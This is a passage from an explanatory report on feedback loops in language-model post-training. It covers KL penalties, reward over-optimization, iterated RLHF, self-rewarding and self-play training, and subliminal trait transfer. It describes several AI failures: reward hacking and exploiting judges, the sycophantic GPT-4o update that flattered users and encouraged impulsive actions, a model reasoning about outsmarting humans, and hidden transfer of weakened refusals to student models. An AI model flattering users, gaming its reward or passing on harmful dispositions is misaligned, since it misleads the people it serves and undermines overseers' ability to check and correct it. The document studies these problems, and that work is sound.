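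Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same result in reverse. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the formula can be rearranged to express the reward as β·log(p/q) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can fit the model directly to the comparisons. DPO therefore still has a reference model and a β. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that β fixes the KL distance in advance in DPO, whereas developers who train with a reward model often adjust β during the run to keep the distance near a target.

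### Fixed and moving anchors

Suppose one number x describes an answer, for instance how much it flatters the user. The reference model's answers follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), the reward is x itself, and β = 2. The optimum is proportional to exp(−x²/2)·exp(x/2), which is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and the same variance. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.5²/2, or 0.125 nats. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

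If developers repeat the training with the original model as the reference each time, the mean is 0.5 after every round. If they use each new model as the reference for the next round, the mean moves by 0.5 a round and reaches 5 after ten. Each model is then only 0.125 nats from its own reference, which adds up to 1.25 over the ten rounds, but the final model is 12.5 nats from the original. A single round with β = 0.2 would have produced the same model. When the reference moves, the penalty limits how far the model drifts per round but not in total.

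So far the reward has stayed the same. In practice it can change with the model, because, as *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) points out, the current model generates the answers on which the next reward model trains. People may also come to like what they are used to, and developers sometimes replace human raters with AI judges. Suppose the slope of the reward is s + k·μ, where μ is the model's current mean and k measures how strongly the model's own tendency feeds back into the reward. With a fixed anchor, the next mean is

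μ(t+1) = (s + k·μ(t)) / β

so G = k/β. The loop is stable as long as k is below β, and a developer who lowers β to get more out of the reward can push it past one. With a moving anchor,

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + (s + k·μ(t)) / β

and G = 1 + k/β, which exceeds one for any positive k. A larger β brings G closer to one but never below it.

| | Fixed anchor | Moving anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Constant reward slope s | G = 0; the mean stays at s/β | G = 1; the mean moves by s/β a round |
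| Slope s + k·μ, with k positive | G = k/β; for k below β the mean settles at s/(β − k) | G = 1 + k/β; the mean runs away |
| Mean after ten rounds with s = 1, k = 0.5, β = 2 | 0.67 | 16.6 |

A negative k means the reward weakens as the tendency grows, perhaps because people tire of flattery. With a moving anchor and k = −0.5, the mean in the example settles at 2, where the slope is zero, for any β above 0.25. Within that range, the penalty affects only how long the mean takes to get there.

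### What the penalty buys in a single round

Training a language model against a reward model nearly always raises the language model's score, but people find its answers better only for a while. This is reward over-optimization, a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect. Because human labels would have cost too much, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then optimized language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

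They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

- best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the methods. By these formulas, best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and loses all its gains at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and loses its gains about 2.7 times further out, or at 7.4 times the KL divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

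Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peak came later and was higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the same proxy than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not over-optimize more. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where extra length helps.

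Gao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with KL penalties of several strengths. The penalty didn't change the gold score at any given KL distance. It made training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping early, and raised the proxy score at each distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The penalty coefficient β therefore determines where training settles on the curve of gold score against KL distance, but doesn't change the curve. A developer who doesn't know where the curve peaks can't tell which β is right. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings, and they set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

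Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as it does in the moving-anchor example, where it is t²/8 after t rounds. This is expected because each step of reinforcement learning starts from the previous step's model. The experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also discourages large moves away from a recent version of the model. This implicit restraint appeared to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

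Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

How far a model can usefully move depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true improvement cannot exceed

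σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The normal example reaches the first limit exactly, since √(2 × 0.125) = 0.5. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further movement brings no gain and risks over-optimization. They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

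Because of the logarithm, even a modest increase in the useful KL budget takes much more data. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the budget from about 7 nats to about 14, and the attainable improvement by about 40%. A hundred thousand comparisons support about 11.5 nats, and the moving anchor in the example exceeds that in its tenth round (illustrative figures again).

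### Repeated rounds of preference training

Developers can get round this limit by collecting new comparisons as the model moves. Gao and colleagues applied their formula to N rounds, each with a new reward model, that share the total distance d equally. If a and b stay the same and the distances add, the final gold score rises by b·d·log N. At the distance where a single round would peak, three rounds would give about 2.1 times the single-round score and four rounds about 2.4 times. Each extra round should therefore add less than the one before.

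*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF directly. The language model had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest language model answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled pairs of those answers, and a new proxy was trained on the labels. Most versions of the experiment were run with eight random seeds.

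Over-optimization shrank with each round. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the model had moved about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at large distances, however the researchers combined the preference data. Training the proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and averaging several proxies was no better than using the latest one, at least for the smaller proxies. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained.

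Each round's starting point made a large difference, and restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust choice. When each round continued from the last model, the model over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A compromise that started each round partway between the previous round's initial and final models improved steadily but did not catch up with restarting. Restarting limits how far the model can go, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that the compromise might do better with more rounds or larger reward models.

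The KL penalty was tiny (β = 0.0001) and the models moved hundreds of nats, so the damping must have come mostly from new labels and restarts. The gold model's preferences were fixed throughout, so k in the toy example's notation could not be positive. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when raters' preferences move with the model.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) built a loop in which the preferences move. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and ran repeated rounds of DPO in which the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original one, as if users always preferred the newest model. When each round started from the previous model, which also served as the KL reference, the trait generally grew, in some runs to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original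 model, the trait mostly persisted or faded. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large data set, and its growth stopped after the second round. These results roughly match the toy example's predictions for moving and fixed anchors, but restarting changes the initial parameters as well as the reference, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

A loop of this kind can also saturate through its data. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a bias in the preference data spread quickly to almost all the model's answers. The researchers then added rounds of new comparisons, restarting from the initial model each time. Later rounds weakened the bias because nearly every new answer already had it, including the rejected ones, so the new comparisons gave the reward model little reason to favour it. The correction also reduced the improvement in the model's win rate.

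### Rewards with heavy tails

The normal example has an optimum because the tail of a normal distribution falls faster than exp(x/β) rises. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, the constant Z is infinite for every β, and the penalized objective has no maximum.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, a new model can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Their construction moves a little probability from ordinary answers to answers with enormous rewards. For illustration, suppose the chance of a reward above t under the reference model is 1/t³. A new model that gets a reward of about 1,000 one time in 100 raises the average reward by about 10, with a divergence of about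 0.15 nats. One that gets a reward of about a million one time in 100,000 also raises the average by about 10, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the reward instead followed a standard normal distribution, an average of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

Kwa and colleagues write the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail and the quality does not, a model can get unlimited reward without giving better answers than the reference model. If both have light tails, the error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering the KL penalty weight β raises true quality without bound.

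The doubtful assumption is that a reward model's errors are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both appeared to have light tails when scoring randomly generated text and a chat model's answers, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the chat model and gained only about 0.02 in average reward. Yet Gao and colleagues had seen true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad, in which case a KL penalty may fail even when the tails are light.

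They don't claim that training will find these low-divergence solutions, which are only one family among the high-scoring policies. But they argue that common safeguards can make the problem worse. For example, holding the KL divergence at a fixed target limits how much true quality can rise, but the reward can still grow through rarer and more extreme exploits.

The simplest remedy Kwa and colleagues discuss is to bound the reward for each answer, or transform it so that its tail becomes light. Designers of Atari-playing systems have long clipped changes in score to between −1 and 1. Bounding the average reward instead does not work, because once the average is near its ceiling, optimization favors the policy closest to the reference. Bounding also distorts the goal when real outcomes have heavy tails. For example, a trading system with clipped profits and losses is penalized no more for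 a ruinous loss than for a moderate one. Other researchers have proposed penalizing changes in the situations a system reaches instead of changes in its actions, but Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty on situations has the same weakness.

### Whether recent recipes keep the penalty

Since 2025, much reinforcement learning for language models has focused on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Developers disagree about whether the KL penalty is still useful for these tasks. *DAPO* (2025), from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, drops it on the grounds that preference training is meant to change a model's behaviour without moving far from the initial model, whereas a model that learns long chains of reasoning may have to move a long way. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives +1 for a correct final answer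 and −1 for a wrong one.

The resulting model scored 50 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 47 for a DeepSeek model built on a base of the same size and 30 for a simpler baseline. The step-by-step comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the KL penalty, so the score shows that training can work without the penalty but not that removing it helped. *UloRL* (2025), a later recipe for very long answers, follows *DAPO* in omitting the penalty.

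Clipping still provides a weaker restraint. In each batch, it removes the incentive to raise a token's probability above 1.28 times its value at the start of the batch, or to cut it below 0.8 times that value. The starting value is reset with every batch, so changes can accumulate. As an illustration, a token whose probability rose by the full allowance each time would go from 1% to near certainty in about 19 batches. In early experiments with the usual upper limit of 1.2, the model's sampled answers to some questions became nearly identical, so the researchers raised the limit to let the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise faster.

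Other recipes keep the KL penalty but change its reference policy during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) name ProRL and DeepSeek's methods as examples of training with reference resets, and show that the methods behind the Kimi models implicitly do something equivalent. They also note that there is little consensus among leading open recipes on basic choices such as the objective.

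Their theory explains why a developer might want to update the reference model during training. They construct a case in which the initial model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Basic reinforcement learning, with or without a KL penalty towards that model, then makes the best answer exponentially unlikely before its probability recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. A fixed penalty strong enough to prevent this would also keep the model from getting close to the optimum. If the developer periodically resets the reference to the latest model, each stage can have a strong penalty, and the stages together can still reach the optimum.

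These proofs treat the reward as the true goal. A penalty that limits how fast a model changes but not how far helps when the reward is right, as it nearly is when a program checks an integer answer, but hurts when the reward is a learned guess at what people want. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes this problem in repeated DPO. If noisy preferences distort one model, the distortion becomes part of the reference for the next. Even with a checkable reward, features that the reward ignores, such as readability, are free to drift once the penalty is gone.

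### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a learned preference went wrong in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

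OpenAI trained its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and user ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

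A small shift in reward weights can make training encourage flattery that it previously discouraged. Suppose that each extra unit of flattery loses one point on the primary signal and gains three points from user ratings. With 20% of the weight on ratings and the rest on the primary signal, each unit lowers the total reward by 0.2 points, while with 30% on ratings it raises the total by 0.2. The effect is zero at 25%. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

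The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and others worried more about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

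The A/B test was a poor check on flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up in training data, they will probably do so in a trial too. In the earlier formula G = a(1−s), where s is the fraction of an error that a check removes, s was close to zero for flattery and may have been negative, since the trial's result counted in favour of the launch.

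The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let qualitative doubts block a launch even when A/B results look good.

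This was a single round, so it gives no estimate of G. But the loop could have closed if the update had stayed in place, because users were already rating the flattering answers and those ratings could have gone into the reward signal for its successor.

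## Models that grade their own training data

Preference training requires comparing answers, and because people are slow and expensive at this, developers increasingly use a language model instead. In the fullest version of this loop, a model writes several answers to a question, a copy of it or another model built from the same base grades them, and the best answers become training data for the next round. The same weakness can then lead the model to write a wrong answer and the judge to miss the error. An independent check, meaning one whose mistakes differ from the model's own, damps the loop.

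### AI feedback

Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2022) uses a language model to criticise and revise answers, then trains a reward model on that feedback. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) cites a 2023 comparison in which training on AI feedback and on human feedback performed about equally well. In both methods the reward model stays fixed while the main model trains, so the reward model's errors do not grow during the run, although over-optimization is still possible.

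*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that an influential early study found about 80% agreement between model judges and people. The disagreements were partly systematic, since the judges tended to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers they had written themselves. Favouring its own answers is a problem when the same model writes and judges them, and the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) notes that accurate rewards are then hard to ensure.

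### Self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues had a model grade its own answers instead of using a separate judge. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of graded answers. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each one out of five, three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair for direct preference optimization.

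After the initial fine-tuning, the model won 9.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4. Two rounds of training on data it graded itself raised this to 15.4% and then 20.4%, gains of about 5 points each. The model also became a slightly better judge without any new grading examples. Its rankings of answer pairs matched people's 78.7% of the time at first, then 80.4%, then 81.7%. The experiment ended while the model was still improving, though Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off.

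The "self-rewarding" models relied more on outside help than their name suggests. Graded examples that Yuan and colleagues had checked against human rankings raised the judge's accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, over four times the improvement from the two self-graded rounds combined. Within each round, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model to decide when training should stop.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues think the training prompts contained too little maths, and conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. The average answer more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the higher win rate, because judges often prefer long answers.

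*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a successor called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own gradings. The reasoning is that when the judge stops improving, the result is saturation and then reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. This third role may sharpen the model's judgement, but it doesn't add facts the model lacks.

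### The blind-spot ceiling

An example with illustrative numbers shows why such a loop saturates. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, 10% contain errors that the judge cannot detect, and 30% contain errors that it can partly detect. The judge cannot tell the first two groups apart, so it accepts 80% of each, and it accepts 40% of the third. If the next model reproduces the mixture of accepted answers, the shares change as follows.

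| Round | Right | Unseen errors | Partly seen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 70.6% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 12.9% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 81.4% | 13.6% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 84.6% | 14.1% | 1.3% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |

The ratio of partly seen errors to right answers halves every round, so partly seen errors have a loop gain of G = 0.5. The judge treats unseen errors exactly like right answers, so their loop gain is G = 1. Right answers and unseen errors therefore stay in a ratio of six to one, and accuracy can never exceed six sevenths, or about 86%. Unseen errors take up a larger share of the output as the other errors disappear.

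A stricter judge with the same blind spot reaches the same accuracy ceiling in fewer rounds. If it accepted 10% of the partly seen errors instead of 40%, accuracy would reach 85% after two rounds and then barely move. A judge that is worse overall but has no blind spot might accept 80% of right answers and 60% of errors of every kind. At the start it lets through more errors than the original judge, 60% against 50%, and the first round only brings accuracy to 67%. But by the fifth round accuracy is higher than with the original judge, and by the tenth it reaches 96%.

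So the overlap between the judge's errors and the generator's matters more in the long run than the judge's average accuracy. A second judge helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. If it misses 90% of those errors, the ceiling rises from 86% to 87%, and if it misses 20% of them, the ceiling rises to about 97%. Two judges built from the same base model are probably closer to the 90% case. Unit tests (small checks that run the code) can have the same problem. Chen and colleagues describe work in which the same model wrote both the programs and their tests, and the tests tended to agree with the wrong code written alongside them. A quality filter on synthetic text has the same limit if it relies on the model's own judgement.

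The ceiling is also the best case, because it assumes that the judge is neutral about the errors it cannot detect. Suppose it accepts 88% of them instead of 80%. The gain for these errors is then 1.1. Accuracy rises to 78% after four rounds, falls back to 70% by the tenth and is below its starting point by the fifteenth. Chen and colleagues diagnose this kind of problem in self-rewarding reinforcement learning, where rewards tied to the model's confidence were too high for confident mistakes. In the example here, an independent check that removed more than about 9% of the undetected errors each round, without rejecting right answers, would bring their gain below one.

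*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the case where the reward for an answer is just the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it, and each new model becomes the reference for the next. Putting that reward into the earlier formula for the optimum raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales them to sum to 1. With β = 2 and two possible answers, an answer with a probability of 60% rises to 65%, 71% and 80% in three rounds and eventually to 100%, while the other falls from 40% to zero. If the model favours the right answer on 70% of such questions, its accuracy therefore ends at 70%. Training can make the model more consistent, which is a real gain, but it cannot change which answer the model favours.

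### Self-play with a program or a vote

In self-play, the model also writes the questions. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has one model propose and solve tasks, and an ordinary Python interpreter checks both the tasks and the answers by running code. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input for it. The task is valid only if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output twice. As solver, the model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples.

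Training used no human-written tasks and started with a single trivial program that returned its input unchanged. For a coding model with 7 billion parameters, the average score on code and maths benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, and the maths part rose by 15.2 points. The method trains continuously rather than in separate rounds, so its gains can be judged by how long they lasted. On tasks like those in training, a model with 3 billion parameters appeared to level off after about 200 steps, while models with 7 and 14 billion kept improving. The larger models also gained more on the outside benchmarks, with 13.2 points for the largest and 5.7 for the smallest.

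In R-Zero, one copy of the model, the Challenger, writes problems that are hard for another copy, the Solver. The Solver answers each problem many times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. R-Zero is often grouped with *Absolute Zero*, but it has no program to judge the answers. The vote favours answers the model already leans towards, so it has the ceiling just described. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that three rounds raised the general reasoning score of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, by 3.81 points.

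The stability of self-play may depend more on how tasks are filtered than on the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) distinguishes the reward from the gate, which decides which of the model's own tasks enter the training pool. With a strict gate, training stayed stable under every reward tested, including one that only measured whether the solver agreed with itself. Without the gate, no reward prevented collapse. When the solver's reward was self-agreement, giving the proposer access to true answers made matters worse, because the solver reached consistent but wrong answers fastest on clean tasks. These results are compatible with the ceiling, since a gate filters tasks but does not correct answers, and a stable loop can still settle on some wrong ones.

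### Ten rounds with a judge that learns

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) has the longest run with separate rounds. It keeps the Challenger and Solver but uses a reward model as the judge and retrains it in every round. To avoid training the judge on its own judgments, the researchers used pairs of answers where they could guess in advance which was better. The Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver is trained to answer well. An answer that the models assemble from solutions to smaller subtasks should be better than one that the Solver writes in a single attempt.

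Chu and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-4B-Base. They used benchmarks with checkable answers (maths, general reasoning, following precise instructions) and benchmarks without them, such as creative writing. The gains below are in points over the untrained model.

| Method | Source of the training signal | Checkable | Uncheckable | Where gains stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Zero | Preferences built from the Challenger's hints | 2.5 | 1.3 | After round 2 |
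| R-Zero | Majority vote | 4.7 | 3.1 | After round 2 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | Fixed reward model | 7.8 | 6.8 | After about round 3 |
| J-Zero | Reward model retrained every round | 9.5 | 11.2 | Still rising at round 10 |

R-Zero and G-Zero declined after their second round. The version with a frozen judge kept up with the full method for three rounds, then stopped improving, as one would expect once the Solver had satisfied every distinction the judge could make. The full method gained about one point a round on average. Retraining the judge added 4.4 points on the uncheckable benchmarks and 1.7 on the checkable ones.

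The result is the best evidence against a fixed ceiling on accuracy, because a judge that is learning can come to see errors it used to miss. If a tenth of the remaining unseen errors in the earlier example became partly visible to the judge each round, accuracy would pass 86%, reach about 93% after ten rounds, and keep rising toward 100%.

Chu and colleagues checked the judge's training labels by asking an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answer in each pair was better. It preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, but the rate later rose to 70% to 80%. For the other type of pair, its agreement with the labels fell from 88% to about 66% as the tasks became harder. Most of the assembled-answer labels were therefore wrong at the beginning, yet the loop improved, perhaps because the other pairs were still reliable.

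The loop was also less isolated than "zero data" implies. Its judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model that had already learned from a large collection of preferences. For every method, Chu and colleagues stopped training when average benchmark scores began to fall and kept the best version, which is also an outside check. Most of the gain on tasks without checkable answers came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 6.2 to 28.6. Scores on both halves of another benchmark, Arena-Hard, never rose above 5. None of the trained models had more than 8 billion parameters. The Solver trained for only 15 steps per round, so ten rounds come to 150 steps, fewer than the 200 or so at which the smallest *Absolute Zero* model levelled off, although steps in different set-ups are only roughly comparable.

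### Does improvement follow the strength of the check?

Chen and colleagues, whose survey has the subtitle *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, arrange checks from strongest to weakest:

- Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers and type systems, accept only what follows from their rules.
- Execution feedback, such as tests, compilers and benchmarks, is reliable but incomplete, because wrong code can pass.
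- Learned judges, such as reward models and language models that grade answers, are only as good as their own competence, and models can learn to exploit them.
- Intrinsic signals, such as a model's confidence or agreement with itself, are the cheapest to obtain and the easiest to game.

They claim that the amount of self-improvement researchers have demonstrated follows this order, but they call the pattern qualitative, "not a measured law". Several results fit it. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that search for better programs and score every candidate automatically, found new mathematical constructions and faster computing kernels. The comparison by Chu and colleagues also fits, since a learned judge did better than a vote on the same base model. In another experiment from the survey, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds,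 and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round restarted their progress. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, likewise report that most self-improvement loops saturate quickly without outside feedback, and they suspect this is because current models have not crossed a capability threshold.

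Some cases in the survey do not fit this order. In one study of reinforcement learning for code, the reward was whether a program passed its tests, a check near the top of the order. The pass rate still climbed and then collapsed within the same run, in some cases almost to zero, and a KL-style penalty did not prevent it. Conversely, a method that samples a model's own code at altered settings and trains on it without any check improved code generation. Another method improved maths, science and coding by letting a model filter its own solutions to unlabelled questions. These gains may come from bringing out ability that the model already had, as Yuan and colleagues suspected of theirs, and nobody has established how far they can go.

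Comparisons across fields are also hard to interpret, because proof checkers exist for mathematics and test suites for code, so a difference between strong and weak checks is usually a difference between subjects too. A fair test would hold the model and the tasks fixed and change only the check. Chu and colleagues come closest, but none of the judges they compare is a program. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that a better check raises the ceiling. Whether a loop reaches that ceiling also depends on things like the choice of tasks and the stability of the training method.

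### Where a program checks the answer

The higher ceiling can be close to 100% accuracy. In the earlier example, 40% of the answers were wrong. If a test suite accepts every right answer and always misses the same 5% of the errors, accuracy on those tasks reaches 97% in one round and stays there. The loop can then learn only from harder tasks, and this is one point where the gains stop. Chen and colleagues describe proposers that settled on a narrow range of problems that earned rewards, leaving the solver with little new to learn.

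The remaining errors can also matter more as training goes on. A solver rewarded for passing tests will eventually find wrong programs that pass, and any fixed benchmark can be exploited in the same way. Checking only the final answer accepts lucky guesses with bad reasoning, so some researchers also reward the intermediate steps. Proof checkers reject invalid proofs but cannot determine whether the theorem is the intended one. The model itself may also limit improvement. The small model that levelled off under *Absolute Zero* is one example, and the survey also cites procedures that models can carry out but cannot learn by fine-tuning on worked examples.

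Gains often carry over to other checkable work. The *Absolute Zero* models trained only on code puzzles, but their maths scores rose more than their scores for writing code. There is less evidence that gains carry over to uncheckable work. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, R-Zero's gain on uncheckable benchmarks was about two thirds of its gain on checkable ones for the 4-billion-parameter model, and about half for the larger model. This transfer is meaningful, but the gains were small (2.3 to 3.1 points), and automatic graders measured them without ground truth.

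A model's reasoning, like readability, can drift when a program checks only the result. For example, the *Absolute Zero* version of Llama 3.1 8B once produced a chain of reasoning about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". *Absolute Zero* treats this as a sign that such loops still need oversight.

Without an outside standard, a model that revises its own work may only make it fit the model's own preferences. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation in which nine models revised drafts in seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and less consistently faithfulness to the original. They also moved the text towards the revising model's usual way of writing. The choice of a research problem is even harder to check, because a poor choice may take months to show, whereas code runs or fails within minutes. Chen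 and colleagues regard this lack of a check as the main reason people still set the direction of AI research.

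## Traits passed from model to model, with regularization as damping

Checking a model's answers for errors can miss a disposition, because a disposition is a tendency across many answers and may not make any single one wrong. Examples are a fondness for some animal, a taste for flattery or a readiness to help with harmful requests. Such a trait can persist in a model whose general quality is good, whereas in model collapse quality itself declines. The trait can pass to a student model trained on the first model's output, even when nobody reading the training text would notice it. If the student then teaches the next model, the loop gain G for a trait is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student picks up.

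### Traits in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues described the hidden route in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) telling it that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They filter out any reply that contains anything but numbers. A student model built from the same base model trains on the remaining replies, without the system prompt, and afterwards often names the cat as its favourite animal.

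Transfer rates vary widely. In one of Nief's experiments, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about animals before training, and in 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The same student's rate was only 12.9% when the researchers removed the default system prompt before testing. Cloud and colleagues found consistent transfer in OpenAI's models but much less consistent transfer in open ones.

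Transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. To see why, suppose the teacher is the starting model after a small change δ in its parameters, and let J describe how the starting model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by Jδ. If a student starts from the same point and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves by a positive multiple of JᵀJδ. The overlap between that step and δ is proportional to the squared length of Jδ, which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any prompts therefore moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, no closer. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so there is no reason to expect its step to line up with δ.

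Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for one sufficiently small step. Real training takes many steps, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) gives evidence from a small digit classifier that the alignment can last. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer between different base models, so the condition is not absolute. Traits also cross between models when the teacher writes ordinary answers instead of numbers, probably because the filtered text still contains faint traces of the trait.

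In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured something close to G for a more worrying trait. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by changing its internal activations, then trained students only on its answers to harmless questions. Their transfer ratio is the student's rise in harmful answers divided by the teacher's. For Qwen2.5, the ratio increased from 0.32 to 0.61 as they weakened the teacher further. For Llama 2, it stayed near zero until the teacher was badly compromised, then reached 0.25 to 0.32.

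In Llama 2, then, the gain rises with the size of the disturbance, the reverse of saturation. The most affected Llama student gave harmful answers to 33% of the test requests. It would probably pass on almost nothing if it became the teacher, since a teacher at 45% had passed on only about three percentage points. But König and colleagues ran only one round, and a trait acquired through training may not transfer like one imposed on the activations.

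### Ten generations of owls

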